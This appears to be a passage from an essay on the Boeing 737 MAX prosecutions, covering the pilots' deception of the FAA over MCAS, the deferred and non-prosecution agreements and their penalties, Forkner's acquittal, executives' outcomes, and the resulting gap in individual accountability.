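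In January 2021, American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept certain promises. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, the safety regulator. They had discovered that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the regulator believed, but did not tell the agency. The regulator therefore left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals didn't mention it. Boeing had a strong reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

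Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty was about 0.24% of Boeing's 2018 revenue, or roughly 42 cents per share. Prosecutors said senior managers had not facilitated the deception.

Later that year, prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that engineers had not told him how they had changed MCAS. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. He was the only individual American prosecutors charged over the crashes.

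In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December, partly because of its process for choosing an independent monitor.

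In May 2025, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea. Under the new agreement, Boeing admitted conspiring to obstruct the regulator and promised more than $1.1 billion: a second penalty of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the families, and $455 million to improve its compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe, but that he had no power to block it for that reason. Relatives of the victims asked a federal appeals court to overturn his decision.

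Boeing's leaders lost much less. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. In 2022, he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle civil charges that they had misled investors. Neither admitted or denied the charges. Shareholders also sued the directors for neglecting safety. That case ended with the directors' insurers, not the directors, paying Boeing $237.5 million.

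Boeing has admitted to a conspiracy for which no court has convicted any individual. This apparent responsibility gap does not show that the individuals deserved too little blame to match the harm. American law makes a firm liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, if they act at least partly for its benefit. Prosecutors built their case on two pilots well below senior management and never tested in a criminal trial what senior managers knew.

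A congressional inquiry in 2020 described failures more like the ferry company's. It found that engineers had made wrong assumptions, managers had withheld information and the regulator had supervised Boeing badly. Making Boeing spend $455 million on its programmes at least addresses such faults, which convicting Forkner would not have done. But prosecutors could have demanded that money and still investigated the executives.
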